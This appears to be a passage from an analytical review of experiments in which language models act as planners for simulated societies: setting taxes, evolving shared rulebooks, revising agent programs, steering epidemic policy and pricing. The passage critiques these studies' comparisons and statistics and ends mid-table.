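The LLM Economist's main benchmark comes from the economist Emmanuel Saez, who in 2001 derived a formula for the best tax rate on an extra dollar earned at income z:

T′(z) = (1 − G(z)) / (1 − G(z) + a(z) · e).

Here G(z) is the value society places on an extra dollar for people who earn more than z, relative to an extra dollar for the average person. The elasticity e measures how strongly people's incomes respond to taxes. If e is 0.25, a 1 per cent rise in the share of an extra dollar that people keep raises their income by 0.25 per cent. The term a(z) compares the income of people near z with the number of people above z. It matters because a higher rate at z discourages people near z from earning more, but collects more tax from everyone above z.

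For example, suppose G = 0.2 and a = 2. If e = 0.25, the best rate is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5), or about 62 per cent. If people respond twice as strongly (e = 0.5), the best rate falls to 0.8/(0.8 + 1), or about 44 per cent.

However, e can change with the tax system, an example of a problem that the economist Robert Lucas described in 1976. A reform based on today's elasticity could therefore change the elasticity, so that a different reform is needed. The formula also assumes that changing the rate in one bracket does not affect how people in other brackets behave. The main argument for a planner that learns from the results of each schedule is that it needs neither assumption.

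In the first of two comparisons, Karten and colleagues used bounded workers and the seven US brackets. The planner's schedule flattened the four lowest brackets, cut the top rate by 5 percentage points and produced 93 per cent more welfare than the US schedule. The researchers had no single elasticity to use in the Saez formula, so they searched a grid of small changes to the tax rates and kept the best result, which they still call the Saez schedule. It produced 114 per cent more welfare than the US schedule, or about 11 per cent more than the planner's.

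The other comparison used isoelastic workers and three brackets. This time the researchers used the Saez formula, with elasticities measured by making small changes to the planner's schedule. The Saez schedule again did better than the planner's. The planner had set lower rates in every bracket, so people worked more but the government redistributed less. Across the two comparisons, the planner came within 10 to 35 per cent of the Saez schedules.

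Karten and colleagues claim in the abstract that the planner improves welfare relative to Saez, and in the introduction that the two are similar. Neither claim fits the reported comparisons, because the Saez schedule did better in both. This doesn't mean the planner failed. The search for each Saez schedule began at the planner's schedule and kept only improvements, so it could hardly end up with a worse one. The result shows that small changes could improve the planner's schedule, but not how well Saez's method would have done without that starting point, or whether a much better schedule exists elsewhere.

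Kleiner's thesis may explain the claim in the abstract. In the thesis, the language model beat a Saez schedule in all six comparisons, but the formula used elasticities from a study of real American taxpayers. Simulated workers may respond quite differently to taxes, in which case the formula would set the wrong rates for them. The Saez schedule that beat the language model used elasticities from the simulated economy itself. Kleiner's Saez schedule also had an extremely low tax rate for top earners, whereas the thesis cites later work by Saez that suggests as much as 83 per cent for people with the incomes of US chief executives.

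The AI Economist showed a similar pattern. In a simple economy that fits Saez's assumptions, its planner only matched his formula. In a richer world, where workers gather materials, trade and build houses, Kleiner reports that it scored 16 per cent higher than a Saez-based schedule on equality multiplied by productivity. The most skilled workers in that world learned to avoid tax by shifting income between periods, a response the formula leaves out.

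Much of the 93 per cent gain over the US schedule could come from tax schedules that the personas found more acceptable. The researchers set the dissatisfaction penalty so that a schedule one bracket away from a worker's preferences would halve the worker's utility. Winning that worker over therefore doubles it, even if income and hours stay the same. In one case that Karten and colleagues plot, the penalty initially lowered the worker's utility by about 30,000 units, but almost all of that loss had disappeared by the final tax year. Llama both sets the taxes and plays the workers, so it may be good at predicting what its own characters will accept, whether or not real taxpayers would agree.

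### Elections

In some runs, the workers elected a planner every tax year. The candidates published their proposed tax schedules and their reasoning before the vote. One promised to cut the tax rate for middle incomes to 18 per cent and to add 2 percentage points for incomes above $1 million, reasoning that founders would support this and teachers would not object.

In a society of three workers, two kept voting each other into office, although no rule required them to form an alliance. Their utilities stayed around 8,000, while the third worker's was about 25 per cent lower. The result resembles a tyranny of the majority, and a welfare function that favours the poor offers little protection if a majority chooses who applies it.

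The society of 100 workers changed its planner almost every tax year, and each new planner reset the tax schedule. Welfare jumped when one found a good schedule and drifted when the next chose badly. This differs from goal drift in a single agent because the planner itself changed. Karten and colleagues argue that elections can do better than a fixed optimal tax when people want different things, since each new planner tries something new. They also say elections stabilise welfare in the long run, which is hard to reconcile with these swings.

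Kleiner found no consistent benefit from voting. Elections with published platforms produced the most welfare when skills were spread evenly, but an unelected planner produced the most when skills followed the US income distribution. Kleiner ran each setup only once, so the ranking could easily change with repetition. Publishing platforms led the workers to elect a wider variety of leaders, but the winners did not have to keep their promises.

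### Larger models and later tax planners

All the comparisons with US and Saez schedules used Llama. In a separate test of 5,000 steps, Llama reached 90.0 per cent of maximum welfare, GPT-3.5 Turbo 97.84 per cent and GPT-4o 98.20 per cent. More capable models seem to do better, and today's are far more capable than these three. The improvement could come from better tax schedules or from workers who were better at choosing their hours, because Karten and colleagues describe the test as replacing the model used in the simulation, which would change the workers as well as the planner. A test that changed only the planner's model would distinguish between these explanations.

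A language model also set taxes well in a simulation with different households and a different score. *TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) simulated 50 households over 120 months, with a Qwen model setting the taxes and a language model playing the households. The score was average wealth multiplied by equality, defined as 1 minus the normalised Gini index, a standard measure of inequality. The Qwen planner did about as well as the US and Saez schedules for the first 40 months, then scored higher than both for the rest of the simulation. It tended to accept less equality when productivity fell sharply and to restore it when production recovered, which the fixed US rates could not do.

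With no taxes, productivity in the simulation stagnated and unemployment rose above 10 per cent, compared with 2 to 5 per cent under the other systems. Wang and colleagues regard this as realistic, but it makes the result above harder to interpret. In their economy, taxing and redistributing income raises output as well as equality, so the planner faces an easier choice than in the standard theory, where taxes discourage work.

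A planner can also try taxes in a model of the economy first, to avoid testing bad ones on the population. Mi, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Economic World Model*, built such a simulator from US data and tested it with a DeepSeek model as the planner. The planner either set taxes directly or proposed several candidates, simulated their effects and chose one. With economic output as the goal, the planner that simulated first generally chose lower and less progressive income taxes. By 2025, simulated people were working 13.29 per cent more hours than under the direct planner, and output was 8.89 per cent higher.

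When the goal was welfare instead, simulating first led the planner to choose higher and more progressive taxes. Final-year welfare was 34.40 per cent higher than under the direct planner, but output was 11.11 per cent lower. With the same simulator, the planner chose opposite reforms depending on the goal.

The tests with output as the goal used five runs per method, unlike the LLM Economist's ablations. However, the planner tried out its taxes in the same simulator that produced the final results. The gains in output also depended on people working more when taxes fell, and the simulator predicted changes in working hours poorly. For individual households, its typical error was 94 per cent as large as the normal variation in those changes, little better than predicting the average change for everyone.

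## Can a loop write rules that make a group better off, and do they survive a change in incentives?

A loop can write a rulebook that makes a group of simulated agents far more productive, as long as the game stays the same. In the clearest test of a change in incentives, the best rulebook became the worst because it still required everyone to pay into a fund that had begun to lose money.

### Six agents and an Overseer

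Constitutional Evolution, the method from *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, searches for rules to be shared by six agents on a grid of 36 squares. A constitution is a short list of instructions, in order of priority, that goes into every agent's prompt. Three agents need 150 units of wood to build a shelter, and the other three need 120 units of stone and 30 gems to build a market. Each agent sees only the squares around it and takes one action per turn. It can move, gather, deposit, send a message, give something away, rest, steal or attack. An attack kills its target a quarter of the time.

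Every ten turns, a program called the Overseer removes the agent that has deposited the least. The game lasts 40 turns, so at most two agents survive. The score for the whole group is

S = max(0, 0.5P + 0.3V − 0.2C).

P is productivity, the average progress of the two projects. V is the share of the six agents still alive at the end, and C is the number of attacks and thefts divided by ten, capped at 1. For the evolved rules, the three terms are 0.456, 0.100 and 0, which gives a score of 0.556. No rulebook can score above 0.6, because the Overseer keeps V at or below one third.

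| Rules | Productivity | Survival | Conflict | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage and hoard | 26% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Be helpful, harmless and honest | 30% | 33% | 0% | 0.249 |
| Written in one attempt | 51% | 33% | 9% | 0.332 |
| Evolved | 91% | 33% | 0% | 0.556 |

The terms for the rules written in one attempt add up to 0.336 instead of the published 0.332, a difference too small to matter.

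The evolved rules' whole lead over the helpful, harmless and honest rules comes from productivity. The researchers included survival in the score to protect the worst-off, but the Overseer removes four agents however well the group behaves. The survival term therefore adds 0.1 for any group that doesn't kill its own members, and a rulebook can't score higher by protecting weaker members.

The productivity figures also look too high for the game as described. One agent is removed every ten turns, so the agents have 60 + 50 + 40 + 30 = 180 turns in total. Gathering one unit takes a turn, so they could collect at most 180 of the 300 units they need, or 60 per cent, even if depositing took no time. The program may count progress in some other way. The ranking is more believable than the percentages, since deposits per agent rose from 6.7 under the helpful, harmless and honest rules to 18.3 under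 the evolved ones.

### How the search found its rules

GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, both plays the agents and rewrites their rules. The search starts from the sabotage rules and runs for 30 rounds in three parallel branches. In each round, each branch picks one of its stored rulebooks, usually a high-scoring one, and shows it to the model with its score, productivity and conflict rate. The model writes a new version, and two simulations score it. Every five rounds, each branch copies its best rulebooks to the next branch. Unlike in OPRO, where the model sees a list of scored attempts, an ordinary program keeps the history and decides which rulebook to show.

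The first rewrite stopped most of the fighting and scored 0.104. By round 18 the best score was 0.517. In round 23 the model made "Deposit First" the top rule, which requires an agent carrying anything its team needs to deposit it at once. The score reached 0.577, and messages and gifts fell from 25 per cent of actions to 0.4 per cent.

Under the helpful, harmless and honest rules, such social actions took up 62 per cent of the agents' time. One agent used a turn to announce that it was about to deposit wood, when it could have used that turn to deposit it. The researchers conclude that agents with predictable habits have less need to talk. That is plausible, but a message in this game takes a whole turn, and staying silent would help less if agents could talk and work at the same time.

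The researchers also stress that concrete rules work better than abstract principles. But their prompt to the model included questions about whether the rules were specific enough and whether agents were wasting turns, so the model did not have to learn this from the scores alone.

The winning rules scored 0.577 in the search and 0.556 over ten runs. The drop is small, even though the search ran only two trials per candidate and could easily have picked a lucky winner. The ten runs include the two from the search, so the other eight should have averaged about 0.551. But the highest score listed for the ten is 0.570, which is impossible if two of them averaged 0.577. The published settings also list only one random seed for the environment. If all ten runs used the same map, they do not show how the rules would work on another.

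Luck mattered more in the search itself. Three searches with a single branch ended at 0.255, 0.364 and 0.536. The worst got stuck on rules under which agents spent most of their time on messages, and those rules were hardly better than the helpful, harmless and honest ones. Two searches with three branches reached 0.577 and 0.530. The researchers credit the exchange of rules between branches for these scores, but three branches also test three times as many candidates per round.

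### Whether the other rules were a fair comparison

The human-designed rules in the table are three general principles. Nobody who knew the grid game tried to write practical instructions for it, though someone who had watched it briefly might well have come up with "deposit first". People can write such instructions well. In *From Agent Failures to Text Policies*, short human-written rules raised the success rate of two small models in text games from 15.6 to 20.6 per cent. Rules that the models derived from their own failures did not reliably beat the original instructions. Of 32 such rules, only seven were usable strategies, and half were shortcuts, wrong or malformed.

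Claude 4.5 Opus wrote one rulebook in a single attempt, while the search tested about 90. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* describes Claude as having explicit knowledge of the objective, but the printed prompt contains only the rules of the game, without the scoring formula, and states that there is no explicit winner. A fairer comparison would be to give Claude the formula, ask for 90 independent rulebooks and keep the best, like the test of OPRO without repeated feedback.

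### Rules from a vote

A group could also write its own rules. *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Phan) compared evolved rules, rules that the agents voted on, and no rules, using three games and 180 runs in total. Both methods began with an empty rulebook. The search that evolved rules ran for 30 rounds before play, and its prompt included the scoring formula. The voting groups played their first ten turns without rules, because they stopped to vote only every ten turns. At each stop, each agent could propose up to two amendments, and a simple majority decided.

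These are the average scores over ten runs per cell, calculated from the published results of each run.

| Game | No rules | Voted rules | Evolved rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 0.257 | 0.319 | 0.458 |
| Public goods game | 0.336 | 0.376 | 0.472 |
| Trading | 0.429 | 0.420 | 0.438 |

Evolved rules clearly did best in the first two games. The gridworld result is weaker support for the method than it looks. Its rulebook has the same seven rule names, in the same order, as the earlier study's, so it is hardly an independent discovery. The Overseer also left no survivors in any run of this 80-turn version, so the winning society was the one that built the most before losing all its members.

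In the public goods game, each of six players gets 10 tokens per round and decides how many to put into a shared pool. The game multiplies the pool by m, normally 1.5, and divides it equally among the players. If all six contribute everything, the pool grows from 60 to 90 and each player gets 15. If one player keeps all 10 while the others contribute everything, that player ends the round with 22.5 and the others with 12.5. Each contributed token brings the group m tokens but returns only m/6 to the giver, so players are tempted to keep their tokens. The evolved rulebook addressed this in three lines, which said that everyone must contribute 10 tokens every round, announce that they will do so, and spend one token on punishing a player who gave less.

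In the trading game, players hold different goods and have private goals, such as collecting cloth and spice. Neither method beat having no rules by more than chance. The evolved rules included vague advice to accept fair offers and "consider rejecting" others. This is probably because no single action suits every trader. Depositing wood or paying into the pool helps the group whoever does it, so the same instruction can serve everyone, but a good trade depends on what the two traders own and need, which a shared rulebook does not contain.

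### When contributing becomes wasteful

Niranjani and colleagues then changed the multiplier but kept the evolved rulebook unchanged. With m = 1, contributing only redistributes tokens among the players. With m = 0.75, it destroys a quarter of the contributed tokens, so six players who each contribute all 10 of their tokens get back 7.5 each.

The table gives the average score and, in brackets, the average wealth per player in tokens, which follows from the published productivity figures.

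| Multiplier | No rules | Voted rules | Evolved rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 (284) | 0.380 (338) | 0.470 (444) |
| 1.0 | 0.422 (261) | 0.465 (292) | 0.475 (300) |
| 0.75 | 0.513 (251) | 0.536 (263) | 0.477 (226) |

The researchers report that the evolved rules went from best to worst. Yet the rules' score rose slightly while the players' wealth halved.

The reason is that the score measures productivity by dividing average wealth by 400m tokens, which is what a player would earn over 40 rounds if everybody always contributed everything. For m = 1.5 this is 600, the best the group can do. For m = 0.75 it is 300, although players who kept all their tokens would earn 400. Because this benchmark falls with the multiplier, a group that always contributes everything gets a productivity of 0.75 at any multiplier. It falls short of 1 only because players stop earning when the Overseer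 removes them.

The ranking within each row is still meaningful because all three groups are scored against the same standard, but comparing scores across rows is misleading. A planner that received only the scores of the evolved rules would have seen 0.470, 0.475 and 0.477, and had no reason to revise the rules. It would need the players' wealth in tokens, or the score of a group without rules, to notice the damage.

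The rulebook failed because it gave the right action without the condition that made it right. Each contributed token changes the group's total by m − 1, where m is the multiplier. This was +0.5 throughout the search, so "contribute 10" was good advice. The rule "contribute 10 if the multiplier is above 1, and otherwise keep everything" would have survived the change. During the search, however, both rules produced the same behaviour and expected score, so the loop had no basis for selecting the longer one. Running the search with several multipliers, including some below 1, would have made their scores differ. Saez's tax formula has a similar weakness if its elasticities are fixed.

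The experiment is unfair to the search in one respect, because nobody reran the search with m = 0.75, which might have been enough to produce a rule against contributing. It is also weaker evidence for voting than it seems. Groups without any rules also beat the evolved rulebook, by 0.513 to 0.477, because their members were free to keep their tokens. Voting raised that figure only to 0.536, a difference that would not be significant after correcting for the study's 18 comparisons. Most of the improvement over the evolved rulebook therefore came from not ordering members to contribute.

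Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game*, also tested the evolved gridworld rules against rivals. Three defenders followed those rules while a search rewrote the rules of three rivals over 30 rounds, rewarding the rivals for outscoring the defenders. The rivals never overtook the defenders and trailed by 0.27 on average. When the rivals' only aim was to do harm, a search with five trials per candidate pushed the defenders' score as low as 0.127. A hand-written 20-line program that walks up to the nearest opponent and attacks killed all the defenders by turn 8.

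Changing the game protected the defenders better than any new rule did. Kumar and colleagues cut a lone attack's chance of success to 5 per cent and set it at 60 per cent when the attacker had an ally beside the target. The rivals rarely managed to coordinate, and their average deficit grew to 0.66.

### The missing punishment

Niranjani and colleagues report that no voting group in 30 runs proposed that agents should pay to punish each other, although experiments with people have shown that such punishment can sustain cooperation. In 29 of the 30 runs, the groups did adopt penalties, such as a 10 per cent cut in a slacker's share, but left it to an authority to apply them. The game had no such authority, so these rules depended on the agents' willingness to follow them.

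The number 30 slightly overstates the finding, because only the public goods game has an action for punishing other players. Agents in the gridworld could have punished others only by attacking or stealing, and traders had no comparable option.

The players punished one another even without a rule. With m = 1, contributions don't change the total number of tokens, so only punishment can reduce it. Each punishment token takes 1 token from the punisher and 3 from the target. Groups without rules ended up about 39 tokens per player below the 300 that full contribution produced, which corresponds to about 58 punishment tokens per run. The study lists conflict as zero in all these runs, but the scores contain a small deduction that matches this amount.

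A punishment rule probably would not have helped the voters much. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that the option to punish did not increase cooperation among language-model agents of any size tested, although it does among people. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven agents chose each round between a group with rewards and punishments and a group without them. Llama 3.3 70B agents almost always chose the group with them and contributed 18.7 of their 20 tokens, about as much as people did in the original experiment. But they gave only 0.06 punishments for every reward, compared with 1.66 among people. Agents using OpenAI's o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length, contributed only 5.4 tokens on average.

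The punishment rule probably contributed little to the evolved rulebook's success either. The rulebook's first line required every agent to contribute 10 tokens, and the agents almost always obeyed, so there was hardly anyone to punish. A run without the punishment rule would show whether it mattered.

### Combining search and self-government

Niranjani and colleagues conclude that a search achieves better peak results, while self-government adapts better when the game changes. The obvious next step, which none of the 180 runs tested, is to have a search write the first rulebook and let members suspend or amend a rule once it stops working. In the public goods game, a vote to drop "contribute 10" would have been enough.

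Whether agents would cast that vote depends on who stands to lose. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, gave groups of five agents a shared fishery and let them write laws as short Python programs. A checker tested each proposed law on a copy of the game and showed the voters its effects. If a majority approved, the program ran every round, so these penalties were enforced. Each agent needed 7 fish per round, so the group needed 35.

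When the lake could supply 50 fish per round, lawmaking raised the share of groups that lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving from 52.5 to 75 per cent. This gain is uncertain because it is not statistically significant after correcting for the six comparisons. In the harshest version, the lake shrinks until it supplies 28 fish, enough for four agents. In that version, the share was zero without laws and 2.5 per cent with them.

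Across all versions of the game, about one proposal in six was for the remedy, a law whose preview named someone to remove, but only 1.6 per cent of these passed. No available law benefits everyone, and the agents who would lose from it can vote against it. Groups that started with a reserve of 100 units did much better, with 27.5 per cent lasting to the end, mostly because they could vote to share out the reserve instead of choosing someone to remove.

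Support also depended on how the ballot presented the law. Rehm took one removal law and varied only the timing of its effect. The law won 8 per cent of votes when the preview named the agent it would remove immediately, and 55 per cent when the removal lay in a future round and the preview showed no victim. Most voters in the second case mentioned the removal in their reasons, so they had not missed it. When the ballot added a line naming the future victim, support fell to 33 per cent.

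## What must the planner be told about the population?

A population's average reward alone may not be enough to determine which way a planner should change its policy, because opposite mistakes can produce the same average. Giving the planner a breakdown of the average can help, as can a short explanation of how the population behaves.

Suppose ten people share a river and an orchard, and apples grow well only if enough people clean the river. Each apple picked is worth 1 point, and each cleaner loses 10 points. The others pick 60 apples if two people clean and 120 if five or eight do.

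| Cleaners | Apples | Cost of cleaning | Total reward | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 | 20 | 40 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 120 | 50 | 70 | −0.21 |
| 8 | 120 | 80 | 40 | −1.80 |

The planner knows how many cleaners its policy provides, but not how many would be best. If it learns only that the total score was 40, it can't tell whether to add three cleaners or remove three. Gallego (2026) calls this **feedback aliasing** in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*: failures that need different corrections produce the same score. A second trial with more cleaners could resolve the ambiguity, since a rise from 40 to 70 would show that they helped, but it would use up a round, and a council can't run many.

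The last column uses the equality measure from Gallego's experiments,

E = 1 − Σ_i Σ_j |R_i − R_j| / (2N · Σ_i R_i),

where R_i is the total reward of person i and N is the number of people. It equals 1 if everyone receives the same positive reward, and it can fall below 0 if some people lose while others gain. With two cleaners, each cleaner ends on −10 and each of the eight pickers on 7.5, so E = 1 − 560/800 = 0.3. With eight cleaners, the two pickers get 60 each and E = 1 − 2,240/800 = −1.8. A planner that also saw these values could tell the two failures apart.

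The planner should not simply maximise equality, though. Equality is highest with two cleaners, but that leaves the river too dirty, and the total is best with five, even though equality is lower. Equality is useful here for diagnosing what is wrong with the policy.

### Ten agents, one program

Gallego tested the idea in two games, Cleanup and Gathering, each with ten agents on a grid for 1,000 steps. Cleanup is a richer version of the example above. Collecting an apple adds 1 to an agent's score, and each use of a cleaning beam subtracts 1. Agents can also attack with a second beam, which subtracts 1 from the attacker's score and 50 from the target's, and removes the target for 25 steps. Gathering has no river to clean. Apples grow back after 25 steps, and the agents do best if they stay out of each other's way instead of fighting.

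The planner, either Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.6, writes a Python program that all ten agents run. Each agent has a number that the program can use, so the agents can still have different roles. The planner then revises the program three times. In one condition, its prompt contains the current program and the average reward from every earlier round. In the other, the prompt adds four social measures with short definitions:

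- efficiency, the total reward per step
- equality, as defined above
- sustainability, the average time at which agents collect apples, which is later if the supply lasts
- peace, the average number of agents that no attack has removed

In both prompts, the planner's goal is the highest reward per agent, so the extra measures give it more information without changing that goal. Efficiency adds nothing new because, with ten agents and 1,000 steps, it is the average reward divided by 100. Any benefit must come from the other three measures or from the definitions.

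The table gives average efficiency, with the lowest and highest values in brackets.

| Game and planner | Reward only | Reward and social measures |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanup, Gemini | 1.79 (1.16 to 2.57) | 2.75 (1.44 to 3.49) |
| Cleanup, Claude | 1.14 (1.04 to 1.32) | 1.37 (1.16 to 1.73) |
| Gathering, Gemini | 4.58 (4.48 to 4.63) | 4.59 (4.50 to 4.65) |
| Gathering, Claude | 3.47 (3.39 to 3.56) | 3.53 (1.60 to 4.58) |

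The results fit the explanation. The averages rose clearly in Cleanup, where too little and too much cleaning can look alike. They hardly rose in Gathering, where Gallego argues that the reward alone shows what to correct. Equality in Cleanup also rose, from 0.13 to 0.54 with Gemini and from −0.47 to 0.09 with Claude.

However, each condition had only three runs, and the ranges overlap in every row. With so few runs, even completely separate ranges would occur by chance one time in 20. Claude's lowest result in Gathering was also far worse with the social measures than without them.

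A later experiment casts more doubt on the size of the gain. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026) used the fuller feedback again as a starting point, and average efficiency in Cleanup was only 1.93 with Gemini and 0.86 with Claude. The Gemini figure is close to the earlier result for reward alone, and the Claude figure is below it. The later experiment was not an exact repeat, because it limited how long the models could reason, while the first allowed the maximum.

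The programs give some support to the aliasing explanation. In a published example written with reward as the only feedback, only four of the ten agents could ever clean, however dirty the river became. A program written with the social measures as well assigned more cleaners as pollution rose. But it also moved each cleaner to a spot where the beam would hit the most waste, and it is hard to see how a low equality figure would lead to that. Adding one measure at a time would show which helped, if any.

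### A good total with a bad outcome for some

A planner can reach the highest total and still treat some of the population badly. In the later experiment, Gallego had a second model, Claude Opus 4.6, redesign the loop by rewriting the planner's instructions, feedback and tools. Its goal was efficiency in some runs and the reward of the worst-off agent in others. Each row below averages two Cleanup runs.

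| Planner | Goal | Efficiency | Equality | Worst-off agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Efficiency | 3.20 | 0.55 | −211 |
| Gemini | Worst-off agent | 3.16 | 0.98 | 290 |
| Claude | Efficiency | 3.12 | 0.66 | −196 |
| Claude | Worst-off agent | 2.57 | 0.91 | 179 |

With Gemini as the planner, aiming for efficiency and aiming to protect the worst-off led to almost the same total but very different outcomes for the worst-off. In the best efficiency run, the program always gave cleaning to the lowest-numbered agents, whose work supplied everyone else with apples. In the best run for the worst-off, three agents cleaned at a time and the roles rotated every 50 steps, so each agent cleaned for six of the 20 shifts. Anyone who saw only the total would have had no reason to prefer rotation. With Claude as the planner, protecting the worst-off reduced efficiency by more, about 18 per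 cent.

This rotation was easy to introduce because every agent ran the planner's program and could not refuse its shift the way a real resident might.

Equality can also mislead on its own. The first program by Gemma 4 26B, a smaller model, made all ten agents use the cleaning beam repeatedly without collecting apples. Each agent finished on −1,000, so equality was a perfect 1.00. If the total is negative and some agents lose more than others, the formula gives a value above 1, so an unequal outcome scores higher than an equal one. A planner therefore needs to know how well people are doing in addition to the equality score.

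Giving the planner every available figure also carries risks. Claude Opus 4.6 tried and dropped 46 changes to the loop across both games. Gallego attributes four of these failures to overloaded feedback, such as long reports on each agent that made the planner overcorrect. A more successful design used a form of directional feedback. It added a warning only if the worst-off agent had lost reward overall, and suggested that the agents take turns at cleaning.

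### What the mayor knew about epidemics

A planner may also have the right figures but no explanation of what produces them. Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan tested this in their epidemic simulation, where GPT-5 nano played the mayor. They left the reported figures unchanged and added one paragraph to the prompt, explaining that infections cause more infections, that the disease slows as people become immune, and that restrictions reduce its spread at an economic cost. The paragraph also described how the public would behave, which differed between the two versions of the simulated city.

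In the city where people ignored the disease unless the mayor acted, the paragraph cut total cases over the year by about a third. The mayor still reacted to rising cases, but earlier and more strongly. Each condition had ten runs.

The researchers also tried averaging the decisions of ten copies of the mayor. Compared with a single mayor, averaging raised cases by about a third without the paragraph and roughly halved them with it. In the city where people became cautious on their own, averaging without the paragraph did only slight harm, and adding the paragraph cut cases by about a third with either one mayor or ten.

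Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan suggest that one bad decision, such as lifting every restriction, can have a disproportionate effect on the average. That seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a bad decision does more damage when there is only one mayor. Averaging removes random differences between the copies but keeps any mistake they share. If nine mayors are too slow to act and order no shutdown, and the tenth orders a 50 per cent shutdown, the average is 5 per cent. The next prompt gives 5 per cent as last week's level, and the mayor's decisions tended to stay close to last week's. Once the copies knew how epidemics grow, they tended to act early, and averaging made that more consistent.

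The mayor seems to have responded more to the trend in cases than to their number. In a statistical analysis of the city without voluntary caution, 1,000 more daily cases in the past week were associated with restrictions about 7 percentage points higher, but 1,000 more in the weeks the mayor remembered were associated with restrictions about 8 points lower. The researchers took the second result to mean that the mayor got used to high numbers. Together, the two results also fit a simpler rule of tightening restrictions when cases exceed the remembered level. Either way, a steady but high number of cases would prompt little action. The memories therefore gave the mayor information that the latest count did not contain.

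The prompt also mixed weekly and daily counts. For scale, it mentioned that the city has 700 flu cases every week, but the epidemic figure next to it was a daily average that looked like a weekly count. When the prompt reported 700 epidemic cases, the city had had about 4,900 that week, so a mayor who compared the two figures would have underestimated the epidemic by a factor of seven. All versions of the prompt had this flaw, so it does not explain why the extra paragraph helped, but it may have delayed restrictions in all of them.

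### What fewer cases leave out

The mayor's instructions were to balance health and the economy, but the simulator did not model an economy, so shutdowns caused no job or business losses. The researchers judged the mayor mainly by forecast accuracy and total cases, and by total cases alone the best policy would be a permanent shutdown.

A rough calculation shows how far this could go. Without restrictions or caution, an infected person passes the disease on at a rate of 0.2 people a day for ten days, or to two people in total. Under a shutdown level G, this becomes

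R = 2 · (1 − 0.8G),

which falls below 1 once G exceeds 0.625. A mayor who kept the city 63 per cent closed all year would therefore stop the epidemic from growing, on average. In the results, that would look like a triumph.

In the city without voluntary caution, the informed mayors had fewer cases partly because their restrictions reduced transmission more, and nobody counted the burden of those restrictions. In the city with voluntary caution, the average reduction in transmission was similar in all four conditions. The informed mayor seems to have done better there mostly by acting sooner, which is a more convincing gain.

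Newer epidemic planners receive much more information but have a similar gap. *EpiWorld* (Memon, Su and colleagues, 2026) gave a planner regional data, official health protocols and lessons from earlier simulated outbreaks. Using US data from the Omicron wave of Covid-19, the planner reduced simulated hospital admissions over eight weeks by 59.3 per cent compared with the historical policy, and by 48.0 per cent without the lessons. The score did not include economic or political costs. The protocols limited these costs indirectly by never allowing a full stay-at-home order in 2,640 decisions.

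The lessons could also do harm. They reflected the Omicron wave, when stricter measures brought little extra benefit. When Memon and colleagues applied them to a first wave, in which nobody was immune, the planner reacted too weakly and results worsened by 12.1 per cent. The explanation given to GPT-5 nano had an advantage because the researchers wrote it to match the simulator. Real advisers may give a planner an explanation that is outdated or wrong.

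National totals can also hide differences between places. According to *Coordinated Pandemic Control with Large Language Model Agents as Policymaking Assistants* (2026), policies from language-model agents reduced simulated infections across five US states by 25.7 per cent and deaths by 34.0 per cent, compared with the real record. The benefit varied from state to state. A planner that received only the two totals could not identify which states needed a different policy.

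### Summaries for groups of situations

The planner may need only results broken down by group, without individual cases or a score. In *When Aggregate Alignment Misleads*, Zhu and Chang (2026) asked a DeepSeek model to improve a simulated hotel's price table, which had 9,000 entries, one for each combination of time, number of rooms left and market conditions. They compared the table with a benchmark, a fixed pricing rule that worked well but was not necessarily the best possible.

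The model received summaries for 12 broad groups of situations. Each summary showed how the hotel's mix of prices differed from the benchmark's and whether prices in that group should go up or down. The model did not receive the benchmark's rule, the benchmark's price in any particular situation, or the hotel's revenue. It could then raise, lower or replace prices in whole blocks of the table.

The table shows revenue per available room in 5,000 new simulated booking periods. The last column gives the total difference between each method's overall price mix and the benchmark's, from 0 (a perfect match) to 2 (no overlap).

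| Method | Revenue per room ($) | Difference in overall price mix |
|---|---|---|
| Starting prices | 102.75 | 1.153 |
| Benchmark | 108.75 | 0 |
| Language model | 108.47 | 0.266 |
| Direct conversion of the summaries | 107.90 | 0.485 |
| Tree search | 98.91 | 0.214 |
| Language model with shuffled summaries | 94.30 | 0.294 |

The model came so close to the benchmark that the remaining difference could be chance. Tree search, a search program that used the same summaries, matched the benchmark's overall price mix better but earned less than its starting prices did. This can happen because the overall mix does not show when the hotel charges each price. Suppose the benchmark charges $150 when rooms are scarce and $100 when they are plentiful, and each situation arises half the time. A hotel that does the opposite has the same price mix, but it loses guests when it has plenty of rooms and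 sells scarce rooms too cheaply.

The shuffled summaries, which looked like the real ones but described the wrong groups, test whether the model used the details. Revenue fell to $94.30 with them, although the overall price mix remained close to the benchmark's. The smaller number of proposals, 200 rather than 2,500, doesn't explain the drop, because five restarts with the correct summaries (100 proposals) had been enough to reach $105.50. A similar test in Cleanup, with social measures from the wrong programs, would show whether Gallego's planners used those measures.

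Most of the improvement did not require a language model. A simple program that converted the 12 summaries directly into prices earned only 57 cents less per room, and the model's main result comes from a single run. The improvement came largely from the feedback, which compared the hotel with a rule that already worked. A council with a new policy problem rarely has such a rule, so it would first have to decide what the summaries should compare its policy with.

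### Letting the model diagnose and rules decide

A model can also describe what people need while fixed rules choose the policy. In *Separating Diagnosis from Control*, Zhong, Su and Witbrock (2026) tested this in a simulated care home with 30 elderly residents over 200 days. Every seven days, Llama 3 8B assessed each resident whose loneliness was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. It named the main cause of their loneliness and rated the priority of social events and home visits.

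A program averaged these ratings and applied the rules. For instance, if the average priority of visits exceeded 0.75, an eligible resident's chance of a visit rose by 5 percentage points, up to a maximum of 50 per cent. The loneliness level at which residents became eligible also fell by 0.02, down to a minimum of 0.4. In another version, Llama received the same averages and set the policy itself.

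| Policy | Average loneliness at the end |
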